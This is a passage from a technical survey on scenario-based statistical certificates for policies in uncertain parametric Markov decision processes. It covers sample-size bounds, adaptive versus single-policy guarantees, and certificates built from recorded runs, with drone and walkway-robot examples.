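
For the same 1,000 scenarios, this reduces 5.4% to about 3.1% and 7.7% to about 4.0%.

When the decision problem is non-convex, the lower end of the interval no longer holds, because a decision may depend on several scenarios and still never fail. The bound given by the binomial sum in d can also fail, even when no decision ever depends on more than d scenarios. Suppose each scenario is a curve from one of two mirror-image families, and all the curves pass through one common point. The decision must be the lowest point that lies on every sampled curve. Two curves from the same family meet only at the common point, which satisfies every scenario. Two curves from opposite families also meet at a lower point, which no other curve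 passes through. With two sampled curves, the violation probability is therefore 0 half the time and 1 the other half. For d = 2 and N = 2, the sum is 1 − ε², which would limit the chance of a violation probability above 0.9 to 19%, but the actual chance is 50%.

The designer also can't fix the sample size in advance, because the complexity may be as large as N. Gallo and colleagues add that the optimum may be hard to compute and that finding the smallest support sub-sample can be very hard. Any support sub-sample gives a valid certificate, but a larger one gives a weaker bound. Campi and colleagues suggest a greedy search that drops each scenario in turn if the decision stays the same without it, which requires solving the problem again N times.

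Special structure can remove these obstacles. Gallo and colleagues study problems in which uncertainty changes only the limits, as when a robot must keep its energy use within a battery capacity that varies from day to day. With q such limits, the allowed decisions depend on at most q scenarios, the tightest for each limit. The risk of any allowed decision is at most that of a convex problem with q variables, so the designer can set N in advance. The result doesn't cover a slippery floor, which changes the effect of each action.

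### How fast the estimate converges

Garatti and Campi prove in *Learning by Compression* that, for β below one half, any valid upper limit on risk that depends only on k must be at least k/N, so only the margin above k/N can be improved. Under the earlier bound, this margin shrinks in proportion to √(ln N / N) in the worst case over k. When a designer counts how often a fixed policy fails, the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

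The October 2026 paper removes the logarithm. With confidence 1 − β, the risk is at most

k/N + max{1/√N, 2 ln(1/β)/√N}

for every k simultaneously. The theorem covers procedures that compress the sample, meaning that they can rebuild the decision from a selected part of it. Here k is the size of that part plus the number of other scenarios that the decision violates. The selection must also have a property called preference: if a part is not the one selected from a given sample, it can't become the selected part when one more scenario joins that sample. As the paper puts it, using the data to learn does not slow the rate at which the designer can estimate the risk.

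This improvement matters only for very large samples. The earlier bound spreads β evenly over the sample sizes from 0 to N − 1, while the new proof puts all of it on a single size, N minus roughly √N. For k = 0, the new bound is 1 − β^(1/√N), with √N rounded down, which is the formula for a fixed policy with only √N samples. With 600 scenarios and β = 0.01, the new bound is 17.5% and the earlier one is 1.1%. Garatti and Campi acknowledge that their choice of weights is typically worse at moderate N. At the same β, the simplified margin 2 ln(1/β)/√N falls to 1% only when N reaches about 850,000.

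### A policy with 20,480 free parameters

In an MDP with 4,096 states and six actions in each, a randomized policy has 20,480 free parameters, five per state because the six action probabilities must sum to 1. If the search for a policy were convex, the designer could apply the theorem with d = 20,480. With a few hundred models, the sum would then include every possible number of failures and equal 1 for any ε, so the bound would give no guarantee. Certifying ε = 0.01 with β = 0.01 would take about 2.08 million models.

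Restricting the search to deterministic policies doesn't help enough. There are finitely many of them, 6^4096, so the designer can multiply the bound for a single policy by that number, as in the example with 1,000 candidates. But the same certificate still requires about 731,000 models.

Lauer (2023), in *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension*, avoids counting parameters. The designer holds the sampled models to a stricter requirement than the specification, for example a crossing probability of 0.95 instead of 0.9, and uses the margin to bound the risk of missing the real requirement. For a broad class of constraints, including polynomial ones, the resulting sample size does not depend explicitly on the number of variables. The bound also holds for any solution that keeps the margin, optimal or not. The sample size still depends on the size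 of the terms in the constraints, and a policy over thousands of states can produce a great many terms.

Observed complexity also doesn't involve the number of parameters, but it requires a search whose result depends on only a few of the models. Training a neural network on all the models at once doesn't meet this requirement. Each model shifts the weights a little, so leaving any one out would give a slightly different policy. That makes k = N and the certified risk 100%.

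Some training methods keep k small. Garatti and Campi cite a general procedure, based on an idea in a 2015 paper by Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, that gives any learning algorithm the preference property. A loop of this kind finds the sampled model in which the current policy does worst, adds it to the training set, trains again, and stops once the policy passes in all the sampled models. If training is deterministic, running the loop on the added models alone would add them in the same order and produce the same policy. The number of added models can therefore serve as k, so the designer gets the certificate without removing scenarios one by one.

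The other remedy is to divide the models at random, search for a policy with one part, and check the finished policy on the rest. The held-out models had no influence on the policy, so the exact binomial bound for a policy fixed in advance applies, however the search worked. The lookup table for the two lanes would fail on every held-out model.

With 600 models and β = 0.01, the two remedies compare as follows:

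| Use of the 600 models | Result | Certified violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| All for the search, observed complexity | k = 1 | 1.5% |
| | k = 6 | 3.0% |
| | k = 20 | 6.5% |
| | k = 100 | 22.6% |
| | k = 600 | 100% |
| 300 for the search, 300 held out | no failures | 1.5% |
| | 3 failures | 3.3% |

When the search depends on very few models, the certificate from observed complexity is about as tight as one from a held-out set. Three failures in 300 held-out models is a rate of 1%, and so is the ratio k/N for a complexity of 6 in 600. The two certificates are nearly equal, but the search with observed complexity could use twice as many models. This advantage disappears quickly as k grows. A policy with a complexity of 20 might be excellent, but its certificate can't be better than 6.5%, whereas a held-out set would give 1.5% if the policy passed in all 300 models.

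A certificate from held-out models applies only to the policy that the designer checked, so retraining on all 600 models afterwards produces a new policy without a certificate. The designer also cannot keep adjusting the policy until it passes, because the held-out models then become part of the search. If the designer checks 100 finished policies on the same 300 held-out models and keeps one that passes in all of them, each check can use only a hundredth of β, and the certified risk rises from 1.5% to 3.0%.

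Holding out models takes only the time to draw and check them if a simulator produces them. But when each model takes a morning of measurements on a real floor, it makes more sense to design a search whose result depends on few of them than to set half of them aside.

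## Does the guarantee cover one policy for every environment or a different policy for each?

The certificates in the previous section apply to one finished policy. For the drone certificate in the first section, Badings and colleagues bound the share of weather conditions in which some policy meets the specification, and that policy may differ from one condition to the next. The two kinds of certificate are easy to confuse because both guarantee, with confidence 1 − β, that at most a fraction ε of models fail.

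### Two routes and two winds

Suppose a drone can fly to its target along the north side or the south side of a ridge. The north route is safe only in a north wind, the south route only in a south wind, and each wind blows on half the days. The specification requires a safe arrival with probability at least 0.9. Every day has a safe route, so

P{u : some policy meets the specification in M[u]} = 1.

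A drone that always flies north fails on every day with a south wind, and one that always flies south fails on the other days. Choosing at random doesn't help. To pass in a north wind, the drone must fly north at least 90% of the time, and to pass in a south wind, it must fly south at least 90% of the time. For any policy π that picks its route without knowing the wind,

P{u : π meets the specification in M[u]} ≤ 1/2.

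An adaptive guarantee bounds the probability that some policy passes in a new model, while a single-policy guarantee bounds the probability that one particular policy does. A single-policy guarantee implies an adaptive one, because if a particular policy passes, then some policy does. The converse doesn't hold. For example, if a hundred winds are equally likely and each has a different route as its only safe one, a safe route always exists, but the best fixed route is safe only 1% of the time.

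The distinction doesn't matter if a model passes only when every policy meets the specification in it. Badings and colleagues define some specifications this way, by limiting the highest probability of a bad event that any policy could produce. The resulting certificate covers any fixed policy, but it is available only where even the worst policy is acceptable, which would not be true of any day on the ridge.

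### What the drone certificate covers

Cubuktepe and colleagues and Badings and colleagues both give adaptive guarantees. For each sampled model, the model checker computes the highest probability of success that any policy can reach and compares it with the requirement. The policy for one sample does not have to match the policy for another, which keeps the method simple. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) explains that the optimal policy can change across the parameter range, so exact methods typically have to treat each region with a stable policy separately. Sampling avoids this because the model checker solves each sampled MDP from scratch.

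The guarantee allows a different policy for each environment. In the revision, Badings and colleagues state that they assume the parameter values are observable, and they describe the search for one robust policy as a separate problem. The 2020 version by Cubuktepe and colleagues is less clear. They seek the probability that there exists a policy meeting the specification "for any randomly drawn parameter value", which a reader could take to mean that one policy works for every value.

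In the drone model, each state records the drone's position, the weather (sunny or stormy) and the general wind direction. The drone moves one cell in any of six directions, and the wind may push it one cell further, with a probability that depends on the wind speed. The 900 parameters describe how the weather affects the drone in each zone of the valley and how the weather may change during the day. At β = 0.0001, the bounds in the first section mean that a suitable policy exists on at least 90.6% of days if all wind directions are equally likely, 77.0% if a northward push is twice as likely, and 76.8% if a westward push is twice as likely.

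In simulated flights, the drone passes close to one obstacle when the wind tends to blow it north, but keeps away from that obstacle when the wind tends to blow it west.

The paper's text gives 1,000 samples for each wind distribution, but the caption of its results table gives 5,000. The published bounds fit 5,000, since 1,000 samples would make the gap between the upper and lower bounds about twice as wide.

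Cubuktepe and colleagues tested a larger drone model, with 2,500 parameters and 266,880 states. From 1,000 samples at β = 10^−6, they reported satisfaction probabilities of 0.86, 0.78 and 0.75 for three wind distributions. These figures rely on the 2020 theorem, which treats the observed number of failing samples as if the designer had chosen it in advance. The journal version corrects this.

To benefit from an adaptive certificate, an operator must know all 900 parameters and solve the resulting MDP before take-off. The parameters are weather-related probabilities, such as the chance that a storm will push the drone west in a given zone. Observing the current weather and wind direction is not enough, because these are part of the state and even a single fixed policy can react to them.

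### Searching for one policy

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, look for one policy that needs no knowledge of the parameters. They draw N models and choose the policy with the highest worst-case success probability across them. That worst-case value, λ*, becomes the requirement, and the violation probability is the probability that the policy's success probability in a new model is below λ*.

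The answer depends on which policies the designer allows. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. Under a mixed policy, the agent draws a deterministic policy at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end. Under a behavioural policy, the agent draws a new action at every step from a distribution assigned to the current state. The choice among these can change the best achievable result when there are several possible models, but not in a single known MDP, where some deterministic policy is always optimal.

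On the ridge, if the sample contains one day of each wind, every deterministic policy has λ* = 0, but a mixed policy that picks each route half the time has λ* = 0.5. Suppose each route requires two turns in the same direction, and the second junction looks the same whichever way the drone reached it. A behavioural policy that turns north with probability q at each junction succeeds with probability q² in a north wind and (1 − q)² in a south wind, so its λ* is at most 0.25. The mixed policy still achieves 0.5 because it commits to a route at the start.

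Rickard and colleagues compare methods for each class of policy. The simplest method replaces the sampled models with an interval MDP, in which each transition probability can lie anywhere between its lowest and highest sampled values. The designer then computes a deterministic policy for the worst case. Like other interval methods, this ignores dependencies between transition probabilities.

The interval method also produces a poor certificate. A sampled model counts toward the complexity if it has the lowest or highest value of any transition probability. The drone model has 900 parameters and so about 1,800 extremes, which means practically every one of the 200 sampled models has at least one. The complexity is then N, and the certified risk is 100%.

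Mixed policies come from a game between the designer, who picks a deterministic policy, and an opponent, who picks one of the sampled models. The payoff is the policy's success probability in that model. At the equilibrium, the designer's strategy is the best mixed policy, and the complexity is the number of models that the opponent picks with positive probability. The game is hard to solve because of its size. Apart from a toy model, the smallest benchmark has two actions in each of 153 states, which gives about 10^46 deterministic policies.

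For behavioural policies, Rickard and colleagues use subgradient ascent. The algorithm starts with random actions, finds the sampled model in which the current policy does worst, and adjusts the action probabilities to improve its result there. It repeats this with smaller and smaller steps. They take the complexity to be the number of models in which the final policy's success probability equals λ*, and apply the interval formula from the previous section.

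This count is correct only if the algorithm has reached a unique optimum and the problem is non-degenerate. Rickard and colleagues show convergence in numerical tests but have not proved it. If the algorithm stops early, the policy may also depend on models that were the worst only at earlier steps. A safer count would include every model the algorithm ever selected, as in the training loop from the previous section, but it could be much larger.

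### What a single policy costs

The experiments use 200 sampled models and β = 10^−5. The drone model resembles that of Badings and colleagues but adds a discount factor, which gives less credit for late arrivals, so its success probabilities cannot be compared with the earlier requirement of 0.9. Rickard and colleagues measure the risk by testing each policy on new models. For the method that computes a separate policy for each model, they also compute a policy for one sampled day and test it on another, as would happen if the operator could not observe the parameters.

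| Wind | Method | λ* | Certified risk | Measured risk | Measured risk, parameters hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All directions equal | Separate policies | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.003 | 0.749 |
| | One policy, interval MDP | 0.065 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| | One policy, subgradient | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.077 | 0.089 |
| West more likely | Separate policies | 0.198 | 0.056 | 0.002 | 0.802 |
| | One policy, interval MDP | 0.012 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
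| | One policy, subgradient | 0.102 | 0.440 | 0.068 | 0.071 |
| North more likely | Separate policies | 0.564 | 0.056 | 0.003 | 0.755 |
| | One policy, interval MDP | 0.050 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| | One policy, subgradient | 0.444 | 0.163 | 0.095 | 0.101 |

The adaptive certificate is the tightest, at 0.056, and it holds easily when the operator knows the parameters. When the operator doesn't know them, the policies miss their requirement on about three days in four. The certificate is still valid because it doesn't cover this case, but a reader who mistook it for a single-policy guarantee would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 13.

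The single policy from the subgradient method works about equally well whether or not anyone knows the parameters, but its worst sampled success probability is lower, for example 0.195 instead of 0.301. It also takes far longer to compute. With all wind directions equally likely, it took almost 24 hours, compared with 16 minutes for the separate policies and four minutes for the interval MDP. The interval policy has a low measured risk mainly because its requirement is easy to meet.

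The certified risks differ because the methods use the sample differently. In the adaptive case, the procedure for judging each model does not depend on the other models, so the risk is 1 − β^(1/N), the formula for a requirement set at the worst of 200 values. The subgradient risks of 0.245, 0.440 and 0.163 correspond to complexities of 20, 52 and 9.

This loss comes from reusing the sample, and the designer can recover much of it with fresh models. If the designer fixes the drone's policy and the requirement of 0.195, and 15 of 200 new models fail, about the measured rate, the exact binomial bound on the risk is 0.18 at the same β. The designer could also lower the requirement to the worst of the 200 new values and certify a risk of 0.056, the same as for the separate policies. Neither certificate depends on whether the subgradient method converged.

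In some models, knowing the parameters hardly matters. On the smallest version of a consensus protocol, in which separate processes must agree on a value, all three methods reach the same λ* of 0.967, and a policy computed for the wrong parameters misses it only 0.8% of the time. But in three tests on another benchmark, sav, hiding the parameters raised the measured risk of the separate policies to 0.112, 0.017 and 0.120. Two of these exceed the bound of 0.056.

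The game method finished only on the toy model, which has two decision points. In one comparison on that model, λ* was 0.329 for the best deterministic policy, 0.332 for the subgradient policy, 0.333 for the mixed policy and 0.338 for separate policies. The mixed and subgradient policies perform almost equally well, but the mixed policy has a complexity of 3 and a certified risk of 0.109, while the subgradient policy has a complexity of 26 and a certified risk of 0.285. For a single policy, the two measurements of risk should differ only by chance, because the policy never uses the parameters. They nearly agree for the drone, but on the toy model the subgradient policy scored 0.003 and 0.098 in the main experiment. Both are below its certified risk of 0.366, so the discrepancy doesn't contradict the bound, but it makes the measured values less reliable.

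### Memory

The policies of Rickard and colleagues choose actions from the current state alone. A policy with memory can also use past observations to infer which environment it is in. Suppose the drone can hover safely before it chooses a route, and that each gust comes from the north with probability 0.8 on north-wind days and 0.2 on south-wind days. A policy that counts three gusts and follows the majority picks the safe route with probability 0.896. With five gusts, the probability is 0.942, so one fixed policy meets the requirement of 0.9 on both kinds of day. The policy needs memory because the drone's position doesn't change while it hovers.

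Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, found a policy of this kind by optimization. Their agent observes only whether there is an obstacle in its row, not its own position, and the obstacle may be in any of three places. A policy optimized for one of these places averages at least one collision when the obstacle is in at least one of the other two. A controller with only two memory states determines where the obstacle is and hits it with probability at most 2% in all three cases.

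But a policy with memory can also fit the sample too closely. Rickard and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Raskin and Sankur that, for a finite set of known MDPs, an optimal policy may need infinite memory. With that much memory, a policy could use the observed weather to identify which of the 200 sampled models applied, then switch to the best policy for that model. Its λ* would be excellent. A new day's weather, however, would match none of the 200, so the policy would follow a plan made for a different day. The separate policies failed three times in four for the same reason. The certificate would also be weaker, because the complexity of such a policy is close to N. Rickard and colleagues therefore use policies without memory, which perform somewhat worse on the sample.

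A small amount of memory seems a reasonable compromise, judging by a test in which Galesloot and colleagues optimized controllers on ten randomly chosen models and evaluated them on the full set. In one obstacle benchmark with about 12,000 models, such a controller had a worst-case score of −149 on its ten models and −220 on the full set, where a controller optimized on the full set had a worst-case score of −206. Across the three largest benchmarks, the controllers from ten models achieved 83% to 91% of the performance of those optimized on the full set. These results measure how well the controllers generalize but don't bound the risk in models outside the set.

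Another option is to learn about the parameters before choosing the policy. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes a method for a system whose parameters are fixed but unknown. The method uses recorded interactions to infer a set of plausible parameter values, with a stated confidence, and then computes one policy that is robust across that set. The operator no longer has to know the parameters exactly, and the policy only has to work for values consistent with the data.

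## What if each sampled environment is itself known only from data?

The certificates so far assumed that the model checker had the exact transition probabilities of every sampled MDP. That is realistic when a simulator generates the models, but on a real floor the owner of the walkway has to estimate v by sending the robot across many times each morning and counting the slips. The owner now has two sources of uncertainty, because the sample contains only some of the mornings that could occur and v is only an estimate for each one.

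More crossings on the same morning improve the estimate of v but give no information about other mornings. Treating the estimates as exact is also unsafe. Suppose the owner has the robot cross five times each morning and passes the policy for that morning if the robot never falls. On a wet morning, the robot survives all five crossings with probability 0.599^5, or about 8%, so some wet mornings pass. The basic bound then limits the share of mornings on which the robot would fall at least once in five crossings, rather than the violation probability.

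Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, extend a paper from TACAS 2025 that handles both layers with one certificate. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a set of environments and divide it into a training set and a verification set.
2. Record runs in the training environments and use them to find a policy.
3. Record runs in each verification environment and build an interval MDP from them.
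4. Compute the policy's worst-case performance in each interval MDP.
5. Take the lowest of these values as the requirement, and bound the risk that a new environment falls short of it.

The verification environments serve the same purpose as the held-out models in the third section, so the certificate holds however the training worked.

### From recorded runs to a lower bound

Each run is a series of steps, and each step records a state, an action and the next state. Since the transition probabilities of an MDP don't depend on earlier steps, each time the policy takes action a in state s, the next state is an independent draw from the same distribution. If the policy took action a in state s H times and reached s' in k of them, the estimated transition probability is k/H. Schnitzer and colleagues put an interval around this estimate using the Wilson score formula, a standard method for proportions.

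Let γ be the allowed probability that the interval MDP does not contain the true MDP. The method divides γ equally among the unknown transitions, so the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most γ. Dividing γ = 10^−4 among the 86,912 transitions of the drone model makes each interval only about 1.6 times as wide, because the width depends on the normal quantile, which rises from 3.9 to 6.1.

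Robust dynamic programming then computes the policy's performance when every transition probability takes its worst value within its interval. If the true MDP lies within the intervals, the policy does at least this well in it, so the result is a lower bound that holds with probability at least 1 − γ.

The weakness of interval MDPs described in the first section also applies here, because the worst case can combine the least favorable probabilities in every state at once. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 crossings on a dry morning and falls twice in each of the ten cells. With γ = 10^−4 divided among the cells, the slip probability in each cell could be as high as about 0.024, which gives a worst-case probability of crossing of about 0.78. The true value is 0.980.

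If the owner knows that the same v applies in every cell, they can pool all 9,910 steps. The upper end of the interval then drops to 0.0048, and the worst-case probability of crossing rises to 0.953, which meets the requirement of 0.9. Schnitzer and colleagues call this parameter tying. They also fix any transition probability that the designer knows exactly and estimate only the rest.

The Wilson formula relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for very rare transitions. With 10,000 tries and a normal quantile of 5, the formula's nominal error rate is about six in ten million. But a transition with a probability of 9.5 × 10^−7 occurs at least once in 10,000 tries almost 1% of the time, and after a single occurrence the whole interval lies above the true value. The error in the probability is tiny and would hardly change a lower bound such as 0.95, but an exact binomial interval avoids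 the problem and is safer when a specification depends on rare transitions.

### When some of the lower bounds are wrong

Schnitzer and colleagues verify most policies on 300 models with γ = 10^−4. The probability that all 300 lower bounds are right is 0.9999^300, or about 0.970, so the probability that at least one is wrong is about 0.03. That is about three times the total error probability they want to allow (β = 0.01, for an overall confidence of 0.99), before counting the risk of an unlucky sample of models.

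Their solution is to let a few of the bounds be wrong. Suppose at most w of the N bounds are wrong. The lowest of all N bounds can't be higher than the lowest among the N − w that are right, and each of those is at or below the true performance in its model. The requirement is therefore no stricter than one set by discarding the w worst true values. Nobody knows which bounds are wrong or what the true values are, but this comparison doesn't require knowing them. The scenario theorem for discarded samples, applied to a single variable, then bounds the risk. Adding the two ways of going wrong gives the equation

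Pr{more than w bounds are wrong} + Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) = β, with i running from 0 to w.

This is equation (9) of the paper, written in terms of the number of wrong bounds instead of the number of right ones. It holds for any w chosen in advance, and since nothing in it depends on the data, the designer can try every w and keep the smallest ε. For N = 300, γ = 10^−4 and β = 0.01, the solutions are:

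| Wrong bounds allowed (w) | Probability of more than w | Part of β left for the sample | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0296 | none | no solution |
| 1 | 0.00044 | 0.00956 | 0.0221 |
| 2 | 0.000004 | 0.009996 | 0.0277 |

The published risk bound is 0.027, which matches the solution for two wrong bounds except in the last digit. But the paper describes trying every possible number of wrong bounds and keeping the tightest result, which would give 0.022. The published bounds for discarded models also match the solution for two wrong bounds, so the published figures are looser than the theorem allows.

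A smaller γ would have been a simpler remedy. With γ = 10^−5, all 300 bounds are right with probability 0.997, which leaves 0.007 of β for the sample and gives ε = 0.0164. The intervals would be slightly wider.

The ranking argument from the second section does better still. Mark the worst models until their total probability is ε. The certificate can be false only if every one of the N lower bounds is above the performance of every marked model. A sampled model can contribute to this in two ways. It may be unmarked, which has probability 1 − ε, or it may be marked and have a wrong bound, which has probability at most εγ. Since the models and their runs are independent, the probability of a false certificate is at most

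(1 − ε(1 − γ))^N.

Setting this equal to β gives ε = (1 − β^(1/N))/(1 − γ), which is 0.01524 here. If the models were known exactly, ε would be 0.01523, so the uncertainty about each model barely increases it. Ties between models don't affect the argument. Equation (9) gives a larger value because it counts every wrong bound as if it hid one of the worst models in the sample, but wrong bounds rarely belong to those models.

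The difference matters more when γ is larger. With γ = 0.01, the ranking argument gives 0.0154, while the best solution of equation (9) is about 0.06. A designer who uses the ranking argument can therefore accept a much less reliable bound for each model and use fewer runs to obtain it.

The same reasoning applies to a requirement fixed in advance, such as 0.9. The designer counts the models whose lower bound is below 0.9, applies the exact binomial bound to that count, and divides the result by 1 − γ.

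### How the certificates held up

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks, using 300 verification models for each except the Firewire network protocol, which had 150. They recorded up to a million runs in each model, then measured the actual risk on 1,000 new models. Each of the last three columns gives the measured risk followed by the certified risk.

| Benchmark | Certified requirement | Worst true value in the sample | No models discarded | 5 discarded | 10 discarded |
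|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.7100 | 0.7110 | 0.003 / 0.027 | 0.023 / 0.052 | 0.057 / 0.075 |
| Aircraft collision | 0.5900 | 0.5949 | 0.004 / 0.027 | 0.017 / 0.052 | 0.046 / 0.075 |
| Firewire | 0.1967 | 0.1946 | 0.004 / 0.055 | 0.039 / 0.103 | 0.081 / 0.146 |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 0.7767 | 0.7854 | 0.004 / 0.027 | 0.018 / 0.052 | 0.033 / 0.075 |
| Betting game (coins) | 30.65 | 30.78 | 0.005 / 0.027 | 0.016 / 0.052 | 0.026 / 0.075 |
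| Chain (steps) | 128.0 | 127.2 | 0.002 / 0.027 | 0.032 / 0.052 | 0.054 / 0.075 |

For Firewire and the chain, lower values are better, so the certified requirement is above the true one.

The certified requirements are close to the true worst values because a million runs leave little uncertainty about any one model. The measured risks are also close to what we would expect if the models were known exactly. With 300 exactly known models, the expected risk is 1/301, or 0.0033, if the designer sets the requirement at the worst value, and 0.020 or 0.037 if they first discard five or ten models. Most of the gap between 0.027 and 0.003 comes from requiring 99% confidence, and some from the loose bound.

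As with the manufacturer's 22 certificates in the third section, a designer who compares all three columns before picking one should divide β by three.

The experiments compare two ways of finding the policy. One is the interval method that Rickard and colleagues also tried, applied here to the learned intervals of the training models. These intervals need no guarantee, because the designer uses them only to find a policy. The other is robust meta reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a policy to improve its result in the worst training environment. Neither method is better in every experiment. On the chain, the reinforcement learning policy needs 127 steps in its worst sampled model, while the interval policy needs 485. For the vehicle, the interval policy succeeds with probability 0.785 in its worst model, while the reinforcement learning policy succeeds with probability 0.0002.

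Both vehicle policies have a certified risk ε of 0.027. For the learned policy, this means that its success rate in a new environment will probably be at least 0.0002, which is too low a bound to be useful. When the requirement is set from the sample, ε is the same for a good policy and a bad one, so the certificate has to be read together with the requirement.

These benchmarks test the statistics more than the method's usefulness. The researchers chose the beta and uniform distributions from which the parameters are drawn, and no model has more than 15 parameters. The small measured risks confirm that the bounds hold under the conditions the theorem assumes.

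### Exact checking, simulation and partial models

The scenario bound requires only a lower bound on performance in each model, with a known error probability. An interval MDP can provide this lower bound, but statistical model checking is often simpler. In the 1,000 crossings above, the robot fell 20 times. The exact binomial bound at γ = 10^−4 gives a crossing probability of at least 0.958, compared with 0.953 from pooled intervals and 0.78 from separate ones. The binomial bound can be computed without knowing anything about the cells or what they have in common.

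The owner can also reuse the interval MDP to check a different policy or specification without recording new runs, whereas the 980 successful crossings are evidence only about the policy and task that produced them. But interval MDPs require a finite set of states and a list of possible transitions, which few realistic simulators provide.

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, compute a lower bound for each sampled environment directly from runs of the finished policy, without an interval MDP. They then combine these bounds into one certificate. The environments may differ in their dynamics, rewards and starting conditions, and their states may be continuous. The number of samples required depends on the chosen confidence, not on the number of dimensions. The earlier method becomes more conservative as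 the model grows, because it divides γ among more transitions and takes the worst case over all of them.

Their first example is almost the same as the walkway, but with five steps instead of ten. Each environment has its own slip probability, drawn from a mixture of normal distributions. With 250 environments, 1,000 runs in each and 99% confidence, the certified share of environments that meet a requirement is close to the true share but below it at every requirement. Even if all 250 environments were known exactly and all met the requirement, the certified risk could not be lower than 0.018.

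When the transition probabilities are known but the model is very large, the model checker can save time by computing an approximate answer. *Sampling-Based Verification of CTMCs with Uncertain Rates* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) does this for continuous-time Markov chains, in which a system moves between states at random times, as in models of epidemics and equipment failure. It removes all but the states that the system is reasonably likely to reach. Treating all the removed states as targets gives an upper limit on the probability of reaching a target, and treating none of them as targets gives a lower limit. Unlike an interval estimated from recorded runs, this one is certain to contain the exact answer, so it doesn't use up any of β.

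Knowing each sampled environment only from data complicates the scenario bound. Badings, Jansen and colleagues compute several probabilities for each sampled model, such as the chance that an epidemic has died out by each of 26 dates, and look for a box that contains the results of most models. The certificate depends on the complexity, which is the number of models that determine the box. If the probabilities are known only as intervals, the complexity can appear smaller than it is. In one of their examples, three models appear to determine the box when the results are intervals, but the exact results show that four do. They therefore count every model except those that certainly have no influence on the box, namely those whose intervals lie well inside it and away from all the intervals at its edge.

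This count can be very pessimistic. In a railway crossing model with 100 samples, the first rough answers gave a certified probability of only 2.1% that a new model would fall inside the box. After the model checker refined 31 of the 100 answers, all at the edge of the box, the probability rose to 74.7%. The other 69 did not need refining. For a large epidemic model, using rough answers reduced the time for 100 samples from 49 minutes to nine. In the largest fault model, a single exact answer took 15 minutes, which made the exact method impractical.

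The same idea is much simpler with a single requirement such as 0.9, because the model checker needs to refine only the intervals that contain that value. An interval from 0.93 to 0.97 passes and one from 0.80 to 0.85 fails, however rough they are.

### More environments or more runs in each

A designer with a fixed number of simulated runs has to decide how to divide them among the sampled mornings. Suppose the designer can simulate 300,000 crossings, the required crossing probability is 0.9, and γ = β = 0.01. Suppose also that every sampled morning is dry, with a true crossing probability of 0.980. The designer uses statistical model checking and counts a morning as a failure unless the lower bound on its crossing probability reaches 0.9.

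| Mornings | Crossings on each | Dry mornings that pass | Certified violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,000 | nearly all | 0.144 |
| 300 | 1,000 | nearly all | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 300 | nearly all | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 86% | about 0.16 |

With few mornings, the certificate is weak however accurately the designer measures each one. Going from 300 to 1,000 mornings improves it by a factor of three, because 300 crossings per morning are still enough to show that 0.980 is above 0.9. With 100 crossings, a morning passes only if the robot falls at most three times, and about one dry morning in seven has more falls than that. These mornings count as failures in the certificate, even though the policy meets the 0.9 threshold on all of them.

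The best division therefore uses just enough runs per environment to show reliably that good environments meet the requirement, and uses the rest of the budget to sample more environments. The number of runs needed per environment grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true performance and the requirement. If the requirement were 0.97 instead of 0.9, the gap would be 0.01 instead of 0.08, and 300 crossings would be far too few.

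At the extreme, the designer could make a single crossing on each of 300,000 mornings. This would measure the overall crossing probability very precisely, but an average over mornings can hide the bad ones, as the first section explained. The data would still give a crude limit on the violation probability. A morning violates the specification only if its rate of falling is above 0.1, so if the average rate is 0.02, at most one morning in five can violate it.

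The choice between sampling more environments and doing more runs in each may also depend on how long each takes. A simulator can usually produce a new environment as easily as another run in the old one. On a real floor, a new morning takes a day, while another crossing takes a minute. Thirty mornings can't certify a violation probability below 0.142 at 99% confidence, even with unlimited crossings, so the owner gains little from more crossings once every lower bound is clearly above the requirement.

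The analysis of Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues allows a different number of runs in each environment. The designer can add runs only where the result is close if this is planned in advance, for example by allowing two looks at the data and using γ/2 for each. Simply adding runs until the lower bound reaches 0.9 would raise the error probability above γ, because each new look gives a bad environment another chance to pass by luck.

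### What recorded runs cannot show

Every recorded run ends after a finite number of steps, but many specifications have no time limit. If the specification is to reach the far side eventually, the designer can count a run as a success if the robot has arrived and as a failure if it hasn't. Some of the robots counted as failures would have arrived later, so the estimate may be too low but not too high. However, a finite run can't show that a robot will never fall, because a robot that has stayed on the walkway for a million steps may still fall later.

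Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues require that, for runs without a time limit, the score after any number of steps be a lower bound on the final score. They point out that otherwise the score could drop sharply after the recorded steps, however many there are, so no finite data could certify it. The designer can sometimes repair a score that fails this condition. For example, if later rewards count for less and no reward is below −1, the designer can subtract the largest possible future loss from the score so far. If the weight on rewards shrinks by 1% per step, this loss is about 0.004 after 1,000 steps.

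For safety without a time limit, one option is to add knowledge that doesn't come from the runs. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) combines a guarantee that the system safely reaches a target set within a finite time with the condition that, once there, it never leaves. On the walkway, "across" is such a set because the designer defined it that way. The method uses scenario bounds for a condition on each step. If the condition fails with probability at most ε per step, it holds for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 0.905 for 100 steps and 0.368 for 1,000, so the guarantee is strong only if the system reaches the target set quickly.

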